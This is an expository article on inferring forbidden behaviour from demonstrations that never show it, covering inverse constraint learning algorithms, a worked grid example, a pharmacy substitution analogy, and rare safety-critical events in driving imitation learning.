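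We would expect this from the use rate. In the second sentence, most speakers would have preferred *pilked her a box with blocks* if the verb allowed it, so the choice not to say it is informative. In the first sentence, the speaker had good reason to use *to* anyway. Similarly, a pharmacist who phones the doctor with a queue of waiting patients and a box of B within reach gives better evidence of a rule than one who phones on a quiet afternoon. But a model may simply learn less about a new verb from awkward sentences, which would lower the verb's probability in any pattern. Misra and Kim present their findings as hypotheses to test with children.

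### Was every rival use an opportunity?

Wang and colleagues assumed that whenever speakers used the rival form, they could have used the unattested one instead, and they acknowledge that this need not be true. They counted sentences with *let* as well as *make*, so *let her sleep* counts as a rival of *slept her*. But a parent who lets a child sleep has usually just left the child alone. *Slept her* would mean that the parent caused the sleep, so it could not have replaced *let her sleep* in those cases.

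Wang and colleagues note that some of the other uses may have been opportunities, since a speaker can report that a joke made John laugh by saying just *John laughed*. Their comparison may therefore have removed some opportunities and some irrelevant sentences from both texts. This would blur any difference between the models but would not by itself reverse its direction.

The models also had no access to the situations in which people spoke. Participants in the experiments with Freddie's language saw scenes that showed whether the unheard form would have been useful. A model trained on transcripts has to infer this from words alone, as the company does when it has only the dispensing file. Some of the transcripts describe what was happening around the child, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding these descriptions to see whether preemption then appears.

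No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare fine-tuning on two sets of demonstrations that both omit some behaviour, where only one set includes occasions for it. These studies of grammar measure the probability that models assign to particular sentences, mostly using small models trained from scratch, and Guo and colleagues deliberately excluded models trained to follow instructions. The studies therefore don't show whether safety training on examples that never contain a harmful act teaches a model that the act is forbidden.

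## How do algorithms infer a constraint from what the expert did not do?

Roboticists have written algorithms specifically to infer, from an expert's demonstrations, what a rule forbids. Language models, by contrast, pick up whatever they learn about missing behaviour while predicting text. The roboticists' approach is called *inverse constraint learning*, or *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* when the agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward. Most of these algorithms assume that the engineer already knows the expert's reward, a score for each step whose total over the whole run the expert tries to maximize.

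A small grid shows why knowing the reward helps. An expert walks from a start cell to a goal cell and loses one point per step. Known walls leave only three routes: a four-step route through cell X, a six-step route, and a twelve-step route through cell Y. The expert takes the six-step route in every demonstration, so neither X nor Y appears in the data. The route through X is two steps shorter, so its absence needs an explanation. Even an expert with no rules to obey would have avoided Y, because that route is six steps longer than the one taken.

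### Getting the use rate from the reward

The pharmacy company needed to know the number of opportunities and the use rate r. In the grid, r comes from the reward and the opportunities come from the map, because every walk from start to goal is a chance to enter X or Y.

Many of these algorithms use the *maximum entropy* model, which assumes that the expert chooses routes at random but favours those with higher reward. A route's probability is proportional to exp(reward), so here each extra step makes a route about 2.7 times less likely.

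| Route | Steps | Probability if no rule applies | Probability if a rule forbids X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through X | 4 | 0.881 | 0 |
| The expert's route | 6 | 0.119 | 0.998 |
| Through Y | 12 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

The use rate r for X is therefore 0.88. A rule against X removes that route and divides the probability of each remaining route by 1 − r, or 0.12. Seeing the six-step route in all n demonstrations is then 1/(1 − r)^n times as likely with the rule as without it, the same formula as in the pharmacy example.

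One demonstration lowers the probability that X is permitted from 0.5 to 0.11, and ten lower it to less than one in a billion. For Y, r is only 0.0025 even after X has been ruled out, so ten demonstrations lower the probability that Y is permitted only from 0.5 to 0.494, which leaves open whether Y is permitted.

These figures depend on how erratic the expert is. If each extra step made a route only about 10% less likely, an unconstrained expert would walk through Y in one run out of five, and its absence from the expert's runs would be real evidence that Y was forbidden.

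### Treating cheaper routes as unsafe

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the expert always finds the best permitted route. The use rate is then 1 for a route that would have been the best and 0 for any route worse than the one the expert took. The method has four steps.

1. Calculate the cost of a demonstration.
2. Generate other trajectories between the same start and goal that cost less and obey every known limit, such as how fast the agent can move.
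3. Mark every cell in the demonstrations as safe, and require each cheaper trajectory to contain at least one unsafe cell.
4. Search for a map of safe and unsafe cells that meets all these requirements.

In the small grid, the four-step route has a lower cost than the demonstration, so it must contain an unsafe cell. If the expert has crossed every other cell on that route, the unsafe cell is X. The method never generates the route through Y, because that route has a higher cost than the demonstration.

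A long trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the expert's objective is weak evidence about any one of its cells, since any of them might be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore kept most of the demonstration fixed and varied a short stretch. If the new trajectory scores better and differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be unsafe.

They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstration there are 2^25 possible maps, about 34 million. This is how many remained:

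| Demonstrations | Maps left, using only the expert's routes | Maps left, using cheaper trajectories too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the expert's routes alone leave eight cells undetermined, so 2^8, or 256, maps remain possible. A closed-world learner would forbid all eight. The status of six can be inferred from trajectories that would have scored better than the expert's. At least one of the last two is unsafe, but the evidence doesn't show which, because no better-scoring trajectory passes through just one of them. More demonstrations would not help, since Chou and colleagues found no task in this grid that could distinguish the two cells.

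The method can also report this uncertainty. The program checks a cell by assuming it is safe and searching for a map that fits. If no map fits, the cell must be unsafe. An unvisited cell that passes the test remains undetermined, a category that a yes-or-no map lacks.

Chou and colleagues also proved that if the agent moves at most a distance d in one step, such evidence can identify for certain only those forbidden states within d of the edge of the forbidden area. A path that goes deeper has to land in this outer shell first, so the shell is enough to explain why the expert avoided the path. The deep interior is in the same position as Y. Even parts of the shell may be impossible to identify when cost is just distance, because a straight line is already the shortest path, so an expert who walks straight along a wall provides no evidence that it is there.

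Real experts don't always find the best route. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues recorded people steering round a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory with a cost below 90% of the person's own as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, they lowered the probability that it was unsafe steadily to zero, because the driver may have missed a slightly better line. Errors were larger in this experiment than in any other they reported.

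### Why the likeliest constraint forbids too much

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, uses the maximum entropy model to allow for imperfect experts. The algorithm calculates how often each state, action and feature (a property such as the colour of a cell) would appear in the behaviour of an expert with no extra rules. It discards those that appear in a demonstration, forbids the most frequent of the rest, recalculates the frequencies and repeats.

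Scobee and Sastry point out that without some limit, the algorithm would eventually forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. If it may forbid any combination of states and actions, the demonstrations are always most likely under the most restrictive combination that still allows them. In the small grid, forbidding Y makes each demonstration about 0.25% more likely, and it can never make one less likely. So the most likely set of constraints includes Y after a single demonstration.

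The problem is that the method picks the most likely set of constraints, however small its lead over the alternatives. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on this method, assumes at the outset that all sets of constraints are equally probable. On that assumption, the probability of a rule against Y after ten demonstrations is only 0.506, but the most likely set still includes that rule.

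*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that penalizes the number of constraints. The penalty works like a prior belief that prohibitions are rare, and the engineer has to choose its strength.

Scobee and Sastry instead stop when another constraint would barely improve the fit. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts exactly the mix of routes in the demonstrations. In the small grid, forbidding X reduces the divergence from 2.13 to 0.0025, so forbidding Y as well could reduce it by at most 0.0025. This is below their threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm forbids only X and stops.

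For this model, the improvement from one more constraint is −ln(1 − r), so a threshold of 0.1 admits a constraint only if r is above about 9.5%, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry chose this measure so that the rule would not change with the size of the data set, but it means that the algorithm accepts weak evidence when demonstrations are few. If r is 10%, five demonstrations would all miss a permitted cell 59% of the time, and the algorithm would forbid the cell whenever they did.

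Their simulations on a nine-by-nine grid fit this. The share of false constraints fell as the number of demonstrations rose. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the data closely, but many of its constraints were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the constraints it found were real, but it missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have moved that way even without the ban, and the absence of such moves was almost no evidence for it.

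They also ran the algorithm on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle but missed some of its cells and added three false constraints.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, described the problem as a game between two programs. The policy player looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, and the constraint player looks for a constraint that this policy breaks and the expert respects. The objective is

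max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of: J(π_E, R − λc) − J(π, R − λc)

Here R is the known reward, π_E is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. The constraint c assigns a penalty to each state and action, and λ sets the penalty's weight. J(π, f) is the expected total of f over a run of policy π. The expression is the expert's penalised score minus the learner's. The policy player minimises this difference by scoring well, and the constraint player maximises it by penalising whatever the learner does and the expert doesn't.

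In practice the players take turns. The policy player trains under the current constraint and may break it no more than the expert does. The constraint player then compares the expert with all the learner's policies so far and chooses a new constraint. In the small grid, the learner begins by walking through X, and the constraint player penalises X. The learner then takes the expert's six-step route, which leaves nothing to penalise, so the constraint player never penalises Y.

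Kim and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints gives a policy that earns no less than the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. This guarantee covers only the task in the demonstrations, so the learned constraint may still be wrong elsewhere. They note that there is no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

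The game also has a version that forbids too much. Engineers often use *entropy regularisation*, which gives the learner a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A learner with this bonus has some chance of reaching every reachable state. It now walks through Y in about one run in 400, while the expert never does. Penalising Y therefore lowers the learner's score slightly without lowering the expert's, which improves the constraint player's result. The same is true of every other state the expert did not visit, so the constraint player does best by forbidding them all. A learner later given a task whose goal lies beyond Y cannot complete it.

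### Ten tasks in one maze

Kim and colleagues' remedy was to collect demonstrations of several tasks that share the same rules but have different rewards. One constraint has to fit all of them, so the objective becomes the sum of the single-task expressions, with a separate λ for each task. In the small grid, the first task gave the expert no reason to enter Y, but suppose the shortest route to a new goal runs through it. If the expert takes that route, Y is permitted, whereas a detour is good evidence of a rule against entering it.

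They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. Each of the ten tasks started on the left and ended at a cell in the right-hand column. The learner never interacted with the real maze during training.

When the learner had data from only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. With data from all ten tasks, it approximately recovered the real walls, and its policies matched the experts' reward and violations on every task.

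Kim and colleagues tried learning ten constraints separately and then combining the maps, either by averaging them or by taking the maximum, but neither method gave a usable maze. This is probably because each map forbids most of what its own expert did not do. If only one expert used a corridor, nine of the ten maps may mark it as a wall, and averaging loses the one observation that shows it is open. In joint training, a single safe passage is enough to rule out a wall for all ten tasks.

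Background knowledge can replace extra tasks. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues specified that the constraint was a straight-line limit on the robot's speed or position. One task was then enough to recover the constraint, because the learner only had to find the position of a line.

Without such knowledge, full recovery needs a great deal of data. Kim and colleagues showed that the constraint is identifiable if there are as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which means 100 experts for a five-by-five grid with four moves per cell. The constraint separates safe policies from unsafe ones, and fixing that boundary in 100 dimensions takes 100 independent points on it. Each expert must therefore be one whom the constraint holds back, so that breaking it would have earned more reward, because a policy well inside the safe region does not show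 where the boundary is. Nor can any expert's policy be just a mixture of the others.

They therefore also proved a weaker result that is easier to use. If the tasks are random draws from some distribution, a learner that infers a constraint from enough of them will break the true constraint only slightly more than the experts do, and earn almost as much reward, on average across new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, and halving the permitted error requires four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee is an average, the learner can still do badly on a rare task.

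In the pharmacy example, the different tasks could be branches with different supply problems. Collecting a thousand more records from a branch that always has A in stock would be like sending the expert to the first goal a thousand more times.

### Labelling only the distant states

Another way to limit overreach is to be more selective about which unvisited states count as forbidden. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) borrow a method for training a classifier on labelled examples of one class and unlabelled examples from either class. The states in the demonstrations are labelled safe. The unlabelled states are those visited by a policy trained to earn more reward than the expert. Some of these must be unsafe, since the policy could not otherwise have beaten a near-optimal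 expert, but many are harmless.

The algorithm then measures how far each unlabelled state is from the nearest demonstrated ones. It labels the distant states unsafe, leaves the nearby ones unlabelled, and trains a neural network to separate unsafe states from safe ones. It repeats these steps with a new policy that obeys the constraint learned so far. States that lie on no high-reward route, like Y, never enter the unlabelled set, but the network will still label them safe or unsafe when it generalises.

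The inferred constraint depends partly on the threshold the user chooses for counting a state as distant from the demonstrations. Peng and Billard point out that a threshold of zero makes nearly every state missing from the demonstrations unsafe, while a higher one forbids less. They describe the threshold as the user's belief about how large the forbidden region is. For one simulated robot, they chose it by guessing that about 80% of the states on an unconstrained policy's path were unsafe.

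In a test with limits on a robot arm's speed, the new method learned the forbidden region more accurately than the neural-network version of maximum-likelihood inference from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The overlap between the true and learned forbidden regions, meaning the region they share divided by the region that either covers, was 0.87 for the new method and 0.77 for the older one. The resulting policies broke the true limit in 3.5% of steps with the new method and 28.1% with the older one.

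A low violation rate can also come from forbidding too much. In a task where the arm had to reach a target among tall cylinders, the new method's policy broke the constraint in 0.47% of steps. The learned forbidden region included 94% of the points that were actually forbidden, but more than half of the points in it were safe. The arm could still reach its target, but a target inside the wrongly forbidden space could have been impossible to reach.

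### Only a constraint that holds the expert back leaves a trace

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) combines two kinds of evidence in a method called Counterfactual KKT. KKT stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints.

The conditions are easiest to see with someone who wants to walk as far east as possible and stops at a wall. The person would still gain by going further, but the wall pushes back just enough to prevent it. A number called a multiplier, λ, measures this push. If c is zero at the wall and negative on the permitted side, the best solution satisfies λ × c = 0, so either the expert is right up against the constraint or λ is zero. A second wall far behind the walker has a multiplier of zero, so it drops out of the equations,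 and the walker would stop in the same place without it.

An optimal expert's behaviour therefore contains information only about constraints that change it, such as a rule against X, which changes the expert's route, but not a rule against Y.

The other kind of evidence comes from imagined alternatives. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It learns from the demonstrations how the robot's state changes after each action.
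2. It takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and generates 64 altered versions of the expert's actions.
3. It uses the learned model to predict where each version would lead and how much reward it would earn, including an estimate of the reward still to come afterwards.
4. It keeps the versions that beat the expert's own actions and trains the constraint to mark them as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions a higher-reward alternative must break the constraint. If it did not, the expert could have followed it for 24 steps, continued in the best permitted way and collected more reward than in the demonstration. This is impossible because the expert was already collecting as much reward as the constraint allowed. The proof assumes a perfectly optimal expert, a perfect model of the robot and exact estimates of future reward. In their simulations, which lacked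 these, between 92% and 100% of the alternatives that the algorithm kept contained a violation.

The robot never has to carry out these alternatives, which is the main practical advantage. The earlier method ICSDICE also learns from stored data, but it needs recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. To compare the methods on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of each maze as forbidden, so the overlap measures how well each method ranks the cells, not whether it would have forbidden the right amount. When a planner used the learned maps, the share of steps inside the true forbidden region was also lower in all four mazes, falling from 17.4% to 4.2% in one and from 14.0% to 8.0% in another.

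On five simulated walking and running robots, the method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps in a run of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint learner on only the 50,000 expert steps, but they added 200,000 steps of worse behaviour, some of it unsafe, to train the final policies. The experiments therefore show that one can infer a constraint without unsafe data, but not that one can build the whole controller without it.

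They also used the stored behaviour of mixed quality to test what each kind of evidence contributes. The true constraint permitted between 26% and 77% of that behaviour, depending on the robot.

| Evidence used | Average error in the share permitted | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid alternatives only | 0.526 | Forbids everything, for all five robots |
| Optimality conditions only | 0.232 | Permits too much, for four of the five |
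| Both | 0.123 | Permits somewhat too little, for all five |

Training on the alternatives alone gave the best ranking of unsafe states above safe ones. But the training then contained only examples to forbid, and the algorithm set the threshold so low that it rejected even safe behaviour. The expert's own steps are needed to show where the permitted region begins. When trained on both, the algorithm still rejects some safe behaviour, but much less. For one hopping robot, the true constraint permitted 45% of the stored steps and the learned one only 24%.

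### When the reward or the map is wrong

All these methods depend on knowing what the expert wanted. Suppose the floor of X is slippery, and the expert counts stepping on it as three extra points. The route through X then totals seven points instead of four, so the six-step route is better. Under the maximum entropy model, the use rate for X falls from 0.88 to 0.27, and one demonstration that avoids X lowers the probability that X is permitted only to 0.42 instead of 0.11. An engineer who doesn't know about the floor will mistake a preference for a prohibition. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function because otherwise one can't tell whether the expert was obeying a constraint or pursuing a better score. An expert may also avoid a permitted cell because it leads towards danger.

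To measure how much an imperfect reward matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network's estimate. The average number of violations rose for all five robots, from 15.3 to 89.4 steps per run for one and from 54.3 to 133.5 for another. Training the network to match the reward's slopes as well as its values brought violations down, to 67.0 and 51.1 for these two. But that training used the slopes of the true reward, which an engineer who has to estimate the reward wouldn't have.

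The inferred constraints also depend on the model of what the expert could do. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a model of cars covers speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because its engine is weak. The algorithm infers both as constraints. An agent with a stronger engine needs to distinguish the two, since it may accelerate harder but must still keep to the speed limit.

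The pharmacy company would face both problems. It would have to decide how the pharmacist weighs a patient's second visit against a phone call and the doctor's goodwill. It would also need a model of what was in stock. If that model assumed that B was always available, then each time A ran out and the pharmacist phoned the doctor, the algorithm would treat the call as a choice not to make an easier substitution. It could then infer a ban on the substitution from days when B was also out of stock.

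## Why are rare dangerous situations the hardest case?

Some shortages of A are much more dangerous than others. Suppose A has run out and the patient is allergic to the drug that pharmacists usually give when B is unsuitable. B is then the only treatment in the building. It may save the patient's life, or kill them if it reacts badly with something else they take. The company most needs to know whether a rule forbids B in a *critical context* like this one, which is also where its records are least likely to help.

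### How many records would it take?

Suppose the critical context occurs once in 200,000 dispensings. The probability that 10,000 records contain no instance of it is (1 − 1/200,000)^10,000, or about 0.95. The company can't tell from such a file how rare the context is, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, sixty times the true rate.

If the company could recognise each opportunity and r were 0.3, it would need nine opportunities without a substitution to bring the probability of permission from 0.5 to below 0.05. If B is always on the shelf, nine opportunities take 1.8 million records on average, or almost 25 years at a pharmacy that fills 200 prescriptions a day. The chance that 1.8 million records would contain at least nine opportunities is only about 54%, and the company would need about 2.9 million records to raise it to 95%.

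A pharmacist with no other treatment to offer might be more willing to give B if the rules allowed it. If r were 0.8, two missed opportunities would be enough, but finding two would still take 400,000 records on average.

Driving logs are similarly short of emergencies. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving car company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of logs for unusual situations, such as furniture on the road or another car cutting in. An automatic search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The roughly 2,000 miles that remained cover eleven categories, and some unusual situations, such as construction zones, may not be dangerous, so any particular emergency is rarer still. Fatal crashes are far rarer, at about one per 100 million miles for human drivers, according to Liu and Feng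 (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

Liu and Feng also explain why a neural network learns slowly from the few critical events in its data. Training averages the changes that many examples would each make to the network's parameters. In their model, the changes from ordinary driving average to zero but still vary at random, so they add noise but no information about safety. If one example in a million is critical, and both kinds produce changes of similar size, the average over all examples has at least a million times the variance of an estimate that uses only critical examples.

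Training on critical events alone would remove this noise, but somebody first has to find them. Liu and Feng warn that the network must be trained on near-misses in which the driver escaped, as well as on crashes. The pharmacy's equivalent of these near-misses would be critical shortages that the pharmacist handled well. If the file contains no critical events, giving them more weight has no effect.

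### How skill removes the opportunities

The critical context is rare partly because good pharmacists prevent it by reordering A before it runs low. Suppose A runs out for 1% of a careless pharmacist's prescriptions and 0.01% of a careful one's. If each pharmacist has 10,000 records, the careless one's will contain about 100 shortages and the careful one's about one. A company that records only its best pharmacist will therefore learn the least about shortages. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describes the same problem in driving. An expert rarely comes close to breaking a rule, so the expert's logs contain few or no examples of this for a model to learn from.

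The pharmacist's caution can also make a lack of shortages evidence about the rules. A pharmacist who is not allowed to give B has more reason to keep A in stock, because a shortage would leave the patient with nothing. The earlier calculations left this out by assuming that stock levels had nothing to do with the rules. Suppose the chance that A never runs out during the recorded period is 0.6 if a rule forbids the substitution and 0.2 if the rules allow it. Finding that A never ran out then lowers the probability that the substitution is allowed from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the pharmacist never had an opportunity to make it.

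The company would struggle to estimate the real figures. A pharmacist may also keep plenty of A because patients complain about shortages or the wholesaler gives a discount. If these reasons are equally strong whether or not B is permitted, a full shelf is no evidence about the rule.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

A careful expert avoids the accident and also the events that lead to it. An algorithm that infers a constraint from the expert's behaviour may therefore forbid both. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) investigates what such algorithms recover.

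A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a narrow lane towards a fallen tree, with no room to steer round it. Full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 400/16 = 25 metres. If it is less than 25 metres away and still travelling at 20 metres per second, it will hit the tree.

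The *failure set* contains only the states in which the car has already hit the tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and also every state from which the car can no longer be sure of avoiding the tree, whatever the driver does. (The formal definition allows for the worst possible disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road.)

Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same whether the expert has to avoid the failure set or the whole tube. A driver who is certain never to hit the tree never enters the tube, because nothing the driver does from there can rule out a collision. Staying out of the tube also means never hitting the tree, because the tube includes the collision itself. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations whether the driver's rule is "don't hit the tree" or "don't be within 25 metres of the tree at 20 metres per second".

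They also prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. The learner begins with no constraint and, because of entropy regularisation, has some chance of visiting every state. The algorithm then gives each state the score

log(how often the learner visits it / how often the expert visits it).

The score is infinite for every state the expert never visits. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite scores are exactly those inside it.

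But a skilled driver doesn't visit every safe state. One who always starts braking 80 metres from the tree is never 40 metres away at full speed, although the car could still stop from there. Qadri and colleagues accept that full coverage is hard to guarantee, and they suggest combining demonstrations of many tasks. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, build on this result to train safety filters for robots. They note that if the learner's policy visits safe states that are missing from the expert's demonstrations, the algorithm will forbid those states too. The learned region then includes the tube and an extra margin that reflects the expert's caution, and the demonstrations do not show the boundary between them.

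Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle. One version of the car had about twice as much control over its speed and turning as the other. They collected about 200 expert demonstrations with different starts and goals and inferred constraints from them with Kim and colleagues' game. The less agile car had a larger tube, and for each car the inferred constraint roughly matched the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to states that the experts hardly covered. For the agile car, the tube was hardly larger than the obstacle, so the inferred constraint looked like the obstacle. They think earlier research gave the impression that the algorithms always recover the failure set because it used agile systems. Their test used only one obstacle and a simple model of a car.

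### Using the constraint on another vehicle

The tube depends on how well the expert's vehicle can brake and steer, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may not suit another. A truck that brakes half as hard as the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

| Constraint learned from | Vehicle that uses it | What happens at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| The truck | The car | It starts braking 50 metres from the tree, although 25 would do. |
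| The car | The truck, planning its whole stop in advance | It starts braking 50 metres away, as it should. |
| The car | The truck, checking only its present state | It gets no warning until it is 25 metres away, and hits the tree. |

In the top row, the constraint makes the car more cautious than necessary. Qadri and colleagues add that a borrowed constraint can even leave a vehicle unable to complete its task.

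They also claim that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle makes a less agile one too cautious. This seems wrong if the more agile vehicle can do everything the other can. The car can brake as gently as the truck, so any manoeuvre that keeps the truck safe would also keep the car safe. A safe truck therefore never enters the car's tube, and the car's constraint excludes nothing the truck could safely do. The serious danger is in the bottom row, where a controller applies the car's constraint to the truck, which has to react earlier.

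A pharmacy that gets weekly deliveries might reorder a medicine whenever only 20 boxes remain. An algorithm could infer from the pharmacy's records that stock must never fall much below 20. A branch with daily deliveries would waste shelf space by following this rule, while one with monthly deliveries could follow it and still run out.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. These states would approximate the failure set, because the accident itself is the only state in which failure is unavoidable for every vehicle.

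### Errors cost most where the data are thinnest

Suppose a mistake in the critical context does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary dispensing mistake, and the assistant is equally likely to make a mistake in either context. The critical context then accounts for a third of the expected harm but only one in 200,000 training examples. An assistant that got every ordinary prescription right and every critical one wrong would score 99.9995% on a representative test.

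Tests of driving models have the same weakness. *DriveSafer* (2026) warns that strong average scores hide rare but catastrophic failures. According to the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), dangerous events are so rare in driving logs that standard benchmarks often contain too few of the main risks.

Missing data can also lead to opposite mistakes in an emergency. Ordinary driving logs contain almost no cases of cars leaving the road or hitting pedestrians. A learner that treats missing behaviour as forbidden will rule out both. But Xu and colleagues point out that a car in an emergency may reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an accident, although a common scoring method penalises this heavily. A learner that doesn't treat missing behaviour as forbidden may swerve off the road when it should, but it has not learned to avoid hitting pedestrians.

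### What happens when imitators drive

In *ChauffeurNet*, an early test of pure imitation, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a Waymo driving model on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. The data contained no real collisions, so the model had no explicit examples of what to avoid, and the researchers expected avoidance to generalise poorly. They therefore altered some of the recorded paths, moving the car by up to half a metre and turning it by up to 60 degrees before returning it smoothly to the original path. Some altered paths led into other vehicles or off the road, and the researchers penalised the model for either. For the final version, they also ignored the expert's path in a random half of the training examples, so that only the penalties counted there.

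All versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following well. In 20 simulated scenarios with a parked car, the version trained by pure imitation hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. The versions with altered paths and penalties that still had to imitate on every example also hit it about half the time. The final version hit it in 10% of scenarios. In 20 scenarios where the simulated vehicle started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the final version recovered every time and the pure imitation version never did.

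The penalties and altered paths supplied what the recordings lacked, so the improvement does not show that a model can infer a ban on collisions from their absence. It also does not show that the imitators failed because they treated collisions as permitted, since they may have drifted into states where they had never learned what to do, especially in the recovery test.

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to measure how well imitation works as situations get harder. They trained a classifier to estimate the chance that another Waymo planner would have a collision or near-miss if it drove the same ten-second segment in simulation, and tested models on segments of increasing difficulty. Their combined method trains a model to imitate the expert and also trains it in simulation, with penalties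 for getting too close to other vehicles or the road's edge. The table shows the percentage of segments with a collision or a departure from the road.

| Test segments | Imitation, trained on all segments | Imitation, trained on the hardest 10% | Combined method, trained on the hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50% | 5.14 | 2.71 | 1.76 |
| Hardest 10% | 6.72 | 3.45 | 2.01 |
| Hardest 1% | 9.74 | 5.79 | 2.59 |

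Imitation trained on all segments failed in 4.35% of a separate, unselected test set, less than half its failure rate on the hardest 1%. The published 38% improvement is the drop from 4.21%, the failure rate of a stronger imitation method that also trains in simulation, to the combined method's 2.59%.

Lu and colleagues use difficulty as a stand-in for rarity because they had no direct way to measure how unusual a scenario was. The two can differ, since a hard manoeuvre may stay hard however often the data contain it. Still, more exposure to hard segments helped. Training on the hardest 10% reduced the imitator's failures at every level of difficulty, even though it used 400,000 segments instead of 6.4 million. Training on only the hardest 1% gave worse results at every level than training on the hardest 10%, so an imitator can't learn from emergencies alone.

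The combined method was safer but also made slower progress, covering 88% of the distance the expert drove, compared with 98% for the imitator trained on the same segments. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues examined for the combined method, another vehicle hit the car after it had left the recorded path. Drivers who could brake might have avoided some of these collisions.

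Recent driving models still have trouble in rare situations. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) tested two models in simulated encounters with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. SparseDrive had a collision rate of 28.0%, and DiffusionDrive had a rate of 37.5%. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so in most of them it failed to respond to a danger it had detected. Seyam and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of such encounters in the training logs.

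To test whether missing experience contributed to the failures, the researchers trained each model further on 50 artificial scenes, each with an attacking vehicle and a computed escape. They discarded the 15% of attacks with no adequate escape, which are roughly the states that the backward reachable tube would contain. The collision rates fell to 12.2% and 19.2%, which is good evidence that missing experience did contribute. But general exposure to danger explains only part of the gain, because each model improved most when trained on attacks designed against its own weaknesses. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on its own scenes and by only 6.7 after training on SparseDrive's.

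Copying the expert more closely does not reliably help. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the model trained by pure imitation predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version but drove far worse. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving system openpilot, similarly found that longer training on recordings gave the smallest prediction error among comparable versions but added the most scenes scored zero for a failure that was the system's fault. The effect of the longer training on the overall score was unclear. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) turned ordinary recordings into dangerous encounters and trained two models to avoid the collisions. One of them, UniAD, became much better at predicting safe paths but only modestly better at driving.

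*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to demonstrations, which show a good action but rarely compare it with similar but unsafe ones. A path close to the expert's may still be unsafe. Driving half a metre to one side of it may make no difference on an empty road but can cause a collision beside a parked car.

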